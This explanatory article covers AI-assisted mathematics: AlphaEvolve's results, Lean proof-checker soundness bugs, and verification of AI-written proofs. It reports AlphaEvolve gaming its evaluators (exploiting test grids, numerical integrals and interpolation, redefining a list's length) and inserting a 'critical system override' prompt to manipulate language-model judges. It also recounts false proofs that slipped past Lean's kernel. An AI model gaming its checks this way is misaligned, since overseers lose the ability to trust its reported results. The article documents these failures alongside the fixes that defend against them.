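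AlphaEvolve's algorithm was nevertheless new. A change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from it, but Moran and colleagues proved that no such change can remove them from Kaporin's algorithm, so the two cannot be versions of the same algorithm. The difference has practical value because only AlphaEvolve's algorithm led to a version that works without complex numbers.

### Speed and rounding errors

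The tensor check counts only multiplications, so it is a poor guide to speed for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version with fractions that needs 48 multiplications and 284 other operations, mostly additions, for a total of 332.

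The saving appears when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them. Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a variant that needs about 7*n*^2.79 operations for *n*×*n* matrices if the recursion continues down to single numbers. The school method needs about 2*n*³, which is less until *n* reaches roughly 400. Real programs usually switch to the school method for small blocks, and memory access also affects their speed, so the methods must be timed on actual hardware to find out which is faster. Moran and colleagues observe that fast algorithms are often slower in practice.

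The check uses exact arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how accurate the algorithm is in ordinary use, where rounding errors build up. Some algorithms magnify these errors more than others. Dumas and colleagues compared guaranteed limits on the largest error in the answer. These limits depend on the size of the input matrices, which can be measured by the largest entry or by the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

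| Algorithm | Growth of the error limit (largest entry) | Growth of the error limit (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | *n*^3.585 | *n*^2.772 |
| 48 multiplications, first version with fractions | *n*^4.085 | *n*^2.628 |
| 48 multiplications, more accurate version | *n*^3.605 | *n*^2.335 |

By the first measure, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the error limit by about 17 for the first version with fractions and by about 12 for the other two algorithms. The two 48-term versions differ only by a change of coordinates, and both pass the check of 4,096 coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found that the newer version was almost always the most accurate algorithm they tried on random matrices, which matches the ranking in the last column. Someone choosing between the two versions for scientific computing would need these accuracy results as well as the proof that both are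 correct.

### How much does one multiplication matter?

Davis, who stresses that he is not an expert in the field, doubted that the result had much theoretical interest. Theorists compare methods by their *exponent*, the power of *n* that describes how the number of operations grows for very large *n*×*n* matrices. Applying the 48-multiplication algorithm recursively gives an exponent of about 2.792, slightly lower than Strassen's 2.807, but other methods had already brought the exponent down to about 2.371.

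The theory has since moved much further. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (October 2026) explained an OpenAI method with an exponent of 2.25. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof, published that November, that no method can have a lower exponent. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) already uses the result as a theorem.

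However, a low exponent does not make a method useful. Moran and colleagues point out that many of the earlier record methods save work only for astronomically large matrices. AlphaEvolve's result belongs to a separate, more practical line of research on algorithms for small matrices. Other researchers have already reduced the computation it needs and made it more accurate, but in November 2026 the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still listed 48 multiplications as the best known. Epoch AI thinks 47 is probably possible and rates the problem "moderately interesting". It also warns that more computing power alone might solve it without giving any mathematical insight.

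## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and the flaws it found in its checks

A program can check the 48-term matrix algorithm completely, because only 4,096 totals have to match. Other mathematical conditions concern every point on a curve or every prime number, and a program can test only some of those points or primes. In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* how AlphaEvolve did on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. On several of them, the search earned high scores with answers that satisfied the condition the evaluator tested but not the one the researchers cared about.

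### Two modes and mixed results

In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for one object of a fixed size. Each program starts from the best object found so far and has a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a single program that must build a good object of any size *n*. The evaluator runs the program at a range of sizes and averages the scores. This task is harder, and a high score proves less because the program must work for every *n* but has been tested at only a few.

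AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. It also fell well short on some:

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most unit spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Most points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
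| Longest list of +1s and −1s in which the running sums over every *d*-th term stay between −2 and 2, for every *d* | 1,160 | 380 |

Human advice made a large difference. The list of +1s and −1s reached only 200 terms until the researchers suggested a multiplicative pattern, and AlphaEvolve found the 112-point set after hints about symmetry. It also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none. The researchers aimed to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, so readers can see the kind of failures that Davis found missing from the FunSearch paper.

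### A condition that holds only at the grid points

Suppose a search needs a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests only the multiples of 0.1. The evaluator would wrongly accept *f*(*x*) = *x*(*x* − 0.1). This function equals 0 at 0 and 0.1 and is positive at the remaining test points, but at 0.05 it equals 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025.

A finer grid catches this function but still misses others. If the grid points are a distance *h* apart, *x*(*x* − *h*) passes the check at every grid point but falls to −*h*²/4 halfway between the first two. A mathematician who chooses a function for reasons unrelated to the grid will rarely pick one with this flaw, but a search that tests thousands of programs against the same grid is likely to find one if negative values between the grid points improve the score.

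Exact algebra closes the gap here:

$$x(x-0.1) = (x-0.05)^2 - 0.0025$$

A square is never negative, so the smallest value of the function is exactly −0.0025. For longer polynomials, a computer can use exact fractions to separate all the roots in an interval and then test the sign once between each neighbouring pair.

Another repair keeps the grid but adds a proved limit on how steep the function can be. The slope of *f* is 2*x* − 0.1, which is never steeper than 1.9 between 0 and 1. Every point lies within *h*/2 of a grid point, so the function can drop by at most 1.9 × *h*/2 below the nearest grid value. This gives a safe rule:

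$$\text{if every grid value is greater than } 1.9 \times \frac{h}{2}, \text{ then } f \text{ is positive everywhere}$$

With *h* = 0.1 the required margin is 0.095. The function equals 0 at two grid points, so the evaluator now refuses it.

The rule can also reject valid functions when the grid is coarse. Adding 0.01 to *f* gives a function that is positive everywhere, with a minimum of 0.0075, but fails the check on the same grid. With *h* = 0.005, the required margin shrinks to 0.00475, and the 201 grid values are enough to prove that the function is positive. However coarse the grid, the evaluator never accepts an invalid function, provided that it computes the grid values exactly or rounds them down.

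### How the search earned impossible scores

Georgiev and his co-authors call such exploits a "cheating phenomenon", another name for reward hacking. It appeared in the project's first problem, where AlphaEvolve could propose any function and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and scored impossibly well. The researchers later improved several related bounds by allowing only step functions with fixed step widths. They recommend the same fix for the first problem but did not return to it.

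Another exploit involved triangles in large networks. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triples of points that form triangles, given the share of pairs that are connected. If the points are split into two equal groups and connected only to every point outside their own group, half of all pairs are connected and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, two thirds of the pairs are connected and about 0.222 of the triples form triangles.

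AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted them, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimise. But the true minimum lies above the straight line joining the two earlier examples. With 60% of pairs connected, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.133, while the true minimum is about 0.142. AlphaEvolve placed its networks where the lines cut off the most area, so its total fell below the proven optimum.

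Every network was valid, but the evaluator relied on a false assumption about the values between them. The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds based on two proved facts. As the share of connected pairs rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. With the two example networks, these facts guarantee only that the minimum is at most 0.222 when 60% of pairs are connected. This bound is correct but loose, and adding more networks tightens it. With the new score, the search converged to the correct curve.

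The researchers noticed this mistake because the best possible answer was already known and AlphaEvolve's score was better. On an open problem, the same false score could have looked like a discovery. A surprising result can also expose a human error. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of a target that the researchers believed was exact, because they had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They then conjectured two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

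Exact checks are slow, and the extra time adds up when an evaluator runs on thousands of programs. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that rounded decimals, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A search can safely use approximate scores if its result is then proved. For the 593 spheres, the evaluator allowed overlaps of about 10⁻²⁰, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. The team also reported new *spherical designs*, sets of points on a sphere that give the same average as the whole sphere for certain polynomials. They accepted errors of up to 10⁻⁸ for these designs and left the proof to future work, so the designs are only strong candidates.

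Language models inside an evaluator created a different weakness. In one logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards, and AlphaEvolve's program could ask two yes-or-no questions to find a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but they earned only $83 on average because the models often answered incorrectly. After trying many rewordings, AlphaEvolve wrote one that declared a "critical system override" and ordered the guards to tell the truth. The evaluator scored this trick above the logically correct solution because it earned the full $110.

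### From many primes to every prime

In generalizer mode, even an exact evaluator can't show that a program works at every size, because it tests only some. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the fewest rectangles that cover an *n* × *n* grid except for one square in each row and column. The researchers scored programs only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tilings for those sizes, but when the researchers tested one program at other sizes, its results were inconsistent.

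Large test cases can mislead too. In a problem about sets of *N* numbers with few distinct sums and products, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best general construction, whose count grows like *N*^1.5, for primes near one billion, where *N* is about 31,600. The researchers think the advantage disappears for larger sets, because AlphaEvolve's construction resembles one whose exponent is 2 − *c*/log log *N* for some constant *c*. That exponent rises towards 2 very slowly. At the size tested, log log *N* is only about 2.3, and it does not double until *N* is about 10⁴⁷, which is far too large to test.

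A proof can cover every size of a problem, and the study obtained several proofs for the *finite-field Kakeya problem*. The problem uses coordinates from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime, and arithmetic wraps around as in the cap set grid. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to build one with as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets, and the evaluator averaged the sets' relative sizes over many large primes.

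One of its constructions in dimension 3 works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that a Kakeya set needs at most this many points:

$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The researchers moved from test scores to a proof in four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve found a construction that scored well on many primes.
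2. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the size and wrote a proof.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. For one construction, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, turned the argument into a complete Lean proof.

The comparison in step 3 could have exposed a wrong formula, but only the Lean proof establishes the formula for every such prime. AlphaProof could produce this proof because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the argument needed.

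In dimension 4, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory. It gave only an estimate of the size, with an error term that grows like *p*^1.5, so the researchers had no exact formula to compare with their counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers checked it by hand, as most published mathematics is checked, and did the same in dimension 5.

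The gains were small in all three dimensions. AlphaEvolve's constructions had the same two leading terms as earlier ones and improved or clarified only the smaller terms. In dimension 4, its set matched a published construction almost everywhere. The researchers still valued the result because they had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with that construction, and finding it by hand would have taken a long time.

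### Discovering what the evaluator should have required

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-house experts at Google DeepMind spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The company built an interface based on those lessons. An assistant drafts the evaluator, users can test it with little compute before a long run, and a second AI system looks for known loopholes.

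Bäuerle and colleagues then observed and interviewed 11 outside mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments with this interface over three months. Reward hacking was still a frequent problem. One participant said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. An evaluator that uses the length reported by such a list is relying on the candidate's own code. Copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them there could prevent this.

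Some constraints became apparent only when a search stalled. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but a score that counted only planes didn't show whether the search was making progress. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would help, though the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A DeepMind researcher suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions while the score still favored complete ones. The final check must still require that every edge is sliced.

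Google DeepMind employees wrote this study about their own system and do not report how often reward hacking occurred. But they had little reason to exaggerate it, and their account fits the failures that Georgiev and his co-authors describe.

### New ideas or better numbers?

A higher score does not show whether the search found a new idea or adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four openly available systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. The most common edit changed numerical settings. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines exactly matched lines the search had deleted from an ancestor of the same program.

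The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numbers, using a standard optimisation method and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons on mathematical problems, tuning one program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one case, the full run scored 0.521 and the tuned program scored 0.886. Each run had only 100 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve typically tests thousands of candidates, so these proportions may not apply to it.

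How a program earned its score matters most when people want to reuse it on new inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on programming-contest problems by rescoring the best programs on hidden test cases that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their gains in public score did not carry over to the hidden tests. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

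## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that a proof checker accepted

AlphaProof's Lean proof about Kakeya sets is only as reliable as the program that checked it. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, accepted it too.

The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Despite extensive testing, nobody has found an exception.

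### How Lean separates writing a proof from checking it

People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". A large program, the *elaborator*, turns the tactics into a *proof term*, a complete record of the logical steps. The kernel checks only the proof term.

Lean uses *type theory*, a foundation for mathematics in which every expression has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement that it proves. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that swaps a pair:

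$$(a, b) \mapsto (b, a)$$

Here *a* is a proof of A and *b* is a proof of B. The kernel confirms that the output has the type "B and A". If a faulty tactic produced (*a*, *a*) instead, the kernel would reject it, because the first entry proves A where the statement requires B. Longer proofs have many more steps, which the kernel can check just as mechanically.

The author, the tactics and the elaborator therefore do not have to be reliable, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. This matters because modern proofs are so long. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts 2.5 million lines of code in mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and 13 million in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated in 11 days. Hardly anyone could read that much code, but experts can examine a kernel closely.

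A single flaw in the kernel can be enough to make Lean's proof checking unreliable. Lean has a statement named False that should have no proof, and by the rules of logic every other statement follows from it. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can then prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation or anything else.

As a second safeguard, Lean can export proof terms for a different program to check. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that sceptics can then write their own checker and need to trust only that checker and the logic. Chris Bailey wrote one such checker, nanoda, in the programming language Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another, written in Lean itself, which can check all of mathlib but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

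Lean's official guidance groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For such proofs it recommends external checkers and *comparator*, a tool that extracts the proof term from the author's code and compares it with a statement from a trusted file.

### Two unrelated bugs

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. A week later, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator traced the failure to two unrelated bugs (de Moura, 2026).

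Lean's bug involved definitions of new data types. A family tree, for example, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees, so the definition of "family tree" uses "list of family trees". The kernel handles such nested definitions by generating a simpler auxiliary definition and checking that. If part of the original definition did not affect the data, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary definition and never checked it properly. Kumar's disproof had an invalid expression in such a part.

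Nanoda did check that position, but its old version did not verify the name of a data structure's type when an expression extracted one component from the structure. The disproof used an invalid expression of this kind, so both programs accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, Bailey's checker, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who posted a fix an hour later. Lean's release notes from that day warn that the bug also worked against comparator and advise users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

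Carneiro's checker had the same bug as Lean because he had adapted its handling of data types from Lean's official kernel. A second checker gives much less protection if it reuses code from the first.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the part the kernel missed. The disproof used *metaprogramming*, which lets authors write code that controls Lean itself, to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also edit Lean's compiled files or its memory, so the kernel has to catch every invalid definition by itself.

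It is unclear how much the AI system contributed to the choice of bugs. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had just become public, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. The disproof was also partly a publicity exercise. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a public wager between two specialists named Max and Thomas, Max says Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch a company that uses Candle, a rival proof checker Kumar co-wrote. According to Max, everyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was a cheat, as could Anthropic's model Claude.

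### More bugs, most of them found with AI

Earlier in 2026, Claude had helped people find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant based on type theory. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

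Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs. De Moura said that nanoda, the second checker, caught all of them. According to Lean's notes of 10 August, at least one of the new bugs, like the Collatz bug, could have made comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran without nanoda.

Lean's release of 21 August fixed faults in the kernel and in the software underneath it:

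| Fault | What went wrong | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for statements | The kernel could fail to recognise an invalid expression and skip a safeguard | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; Lean's developers believe Carneiro's checker would not |
| Memory of past comparisons | The kernel's answer could depend on which questions it had already answered | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
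| Memory management | A counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | Yes, if it did not use Lean's runtime software |
| Large-number library | Older versions gave wrong results in rare cases | Yes, if it did not use that library |

The second fault shows how a reasonable shortcut can make a checker unsound. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing. Its test never matches expressions that differ in meaning, but it sometimes fails to match expressions that mean the same thing. It might match *x* with *y* and *y* with *z* but not *x* with *z*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already matched, so it would match *x* with *z* only if it had already matched both with *y*. Every match was still correct, but another part of the kernel relied on getting the same result every time. An OpenAI agent exploited the inconsistency in two ways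 to prove False.

Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no bug. Some proofs have Lean run a compiled program and trust the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, it found a fault in a function that cuts up text. The company used the fault to write a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual check marks beside it. Comparator disallows proofs that rely on compiled code in this way.

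### Would an AI system exploit a bug without being asked?

All the exploits described so far came from people who were looking for bugs or making a point. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reported on 3 December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. Breitner reviewed the Collatz fix and works at the organisation that develops Lean, so he is likely to know about public cases, but less likely to know what happens while AI companies train their models.

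Those companies have reason to worry, because Lean's acceptance of a proof is a convenient reward for training AI systems. In the wager, Max points out that OpenAI has not made clear whether its researchers found every bug deliberately or whether some surfaced through reward hacking. Kang and Kim attribute three of the bugs to adversarial testing, which supports deliberate discovery. AlphaEvolve's record is still a reason for caution, since it repeatedly exploited weak evaluators when the researchers wanted real solutions. A Lean kernel is far harder to exploit than a grid of test points, but a system rewarded for passing the kernel has the same incentive to exploit its flaws.

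Lean has also had loopholes that were easier to exploit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes one in versions before 4.20.0, where a tactic could report success even though the kernel had not verified any theorem. The paper recommends using the strictest available checks whenever Lean's verdict is used as a training reward.

Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof will fool people for longer than Kumar's did. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed proof passes comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. He argues that training on automatic rewards consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice. They can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways with Lean's own tools, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail elsewhere. For example, the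 faulty Collatz definition produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean code.

### Is it worth storing proofs?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's second safeguard is mostly a burden. Isabelle and several other systems use a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, in which only a protected part of the program, the kernel, can create theorems. The kernel carries out each step of a proof and then discards it, which saves a lot of memory. Paulson acknowledged in 2022 that this leaves nothing for an independent program to check.

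Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it has broken down too.

That argument was already weak for the Collatz case, because the fix for nanoda had come out before Kumar published. It became weaker within days, when nanoda rejected the false proofs based on Selsam's first discoveries. Selsam had found those bugs by attacking the kernel directly, but checking proofs with nanoda would have stopped anyone who used them. This protection has limits, since the August bug led both programs to accept a false proof.

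Paulson's other, stronger objection is that systems like Lean build too much into the kernel. Set theory and simpler type theories start from a few principles, from which users can derive complicated data types and recursive functions. The derived features lie outside the kernel, so they cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has nested data types built in, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson admits that deriving everything is slow, tedious work and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

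De Moura defends stored proofs because they allow isolated checking. Lean authors can run arbitrary code while they build a proof, but a stored proof term lets the kernel check the proof afterwards in a separate process that this code cannot reach. The argument for isolation is much stronger now that unreviewed AI systems write millions of lines of proof than it was in 2022, when Paulson thought that designing a proof assistant to resist deliberate attack "smacks of paranoia".

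Lean can keep storing proofs and still adopt much of Paulson's advice. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. The tool rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels.

### A kernel with a machine-checked proof

In October, Lean added a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. The four are nanoda, Carneiro's checker and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

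A false proof is less likely to pass several kernels than one, but the kernels could all share a bug. Breitner therefore wanted a kernel that provably never accepts a proof of False. He first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but he abandoned it because the extra work for every proof made it too slow.

Con-leche needs only one justification, a general theorem about the kernel itself. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof of the theorem under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem says that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. In outline, a model matches each Lean type *t* with a set [*t*] and each expression *e* of that type with a member of the set:

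$$e : t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad [e] \in [t]$$

False corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of False would have to correspond to a member of that set. The set has no members, so con-leche cannot accept such a proof.

The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. It also doesn't slow the checker down. On mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Breitner reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

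A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche work incorrectly, because the theorem is about its source code, but computers run the compiled version. Breitner addressed this with con-ron, an AI-assisted translation of con-leche into Rust. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that relied on a compiler bug would now succeed only if two unrelated compilers had matching faults.

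### What still has to be trusted

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistaken proof through. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which makes this unlikely, but some program always has to do the checking.

Con-leche's theorem also assumes that set theory is *consistent*, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Lean cannot remove this kind of assumption by proving its own consistency, because no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can do that. A stronger theory could prove it, but as Kang and Kim point out, that theory's consistency would then have to be proved in a still stronger one. Few mathematicians worry about this, since nearly all modern mathematics is based on set theory. The version that con-leche needs consists of the standard axioms plus the assumption that some very large infinite sets exist.

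For some statements, such as "this program has no exploit", a proof in a consistent theory guarantees that the statement is true. If the statement were proved but false, some attack would succeed, and a finite calculation could confirm it. Lean could turn that calculation into a proof of the opposite statement, and a consistent theory never proves both. The Collatz conjecture has a more complicated form, because it claims that a suitable number of steps exists for every starting number. Kang and Kim note that for such statements the theory must be sound, not just consistent.

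Size is a more immediate problem than set theory. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. External checkers cannot yet handle projects that large, partly because they must recheck everything after each change. For now, the largest AI-generated proofs, which are the hardest for people to inspect, may also be the hardest to check with a second kernel.

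Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the theorem's formal statement is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got six kernel checks to accept a valid proof of a deliberately misleading formal statement.

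## Checking that a formal proof proves the advertised theorem

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude and released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Programs could check every step without anyone reading the proof, but people still had to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis.

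The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any complex number *s* whose real part (the part without *i*) is greater than 1, the function is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis says that every other zero has real part ½, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

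Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version of the argument, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it, so referees had no paper to read. The code contains no comments, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### A day of checking

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks that he ran at MIT on the day of the release:

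| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 |
| Recheck every file with Lean's official kernel | about 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche, the kernel with a machine-checked soundness proof | 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Compare the theorems with a separate copy of their statements | 21:19 |
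| Recheck every file with Carneiro's checker | about 21:55 |

Every check in the table passed. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types, but a newer version of con-leche could.

Sutherland also listed the axioms that the results depend on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an author who declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms that Lean's main library, mathlib, uses throughout.

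The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The declaration lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked this export, but according to Maier that run had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. This was a small gap, because the official kernel had already accepted all the files in their compiled form.

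On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all six kernel checks after five hours.

Checking a long proof by hand is much slower. The day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

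Masullo's draft at least sets out an argument that people can follow and criticise, whereas nobody could yet explain Alpöge's proof from start to finish. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI models, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why it is true.

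### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to such claims on the Xena Project, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions, which the Lean community then used to assess the Riemann proof:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
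|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts had read the statement, which was already in mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | Several independently written kernels accepted it |

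Compiling can be a serious obstacle to checking a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because unreviewed code could delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. For example, an author could define a new function, give it a name that looks like the zeta function's, and prove an easy theorem about it. Comparator guards against this by checking the theorem against a trusted statement, the "challenge", which, according to Lean's manual, users should write themselves.

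For the Riemann proof, the challenge file contained the five advertised statements with their proofs left blank, and used only mathlib's definitions. As another test, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) writes out the hypothesis in full, without using mathlib's name for it, and derives this version from Alpöge's theorem. Lean accepted the derivation and listed the same three axioms.

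Comparator cannot check whether the challenge itself is correct. If the person who writes it makes a mistake, a proof of the mistaken statement passes.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

A month before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a much more mixed collection. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted the papers on 6 October and said they made progress on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. That left the 719 manuscripts that Eigner and colleagues discuss.

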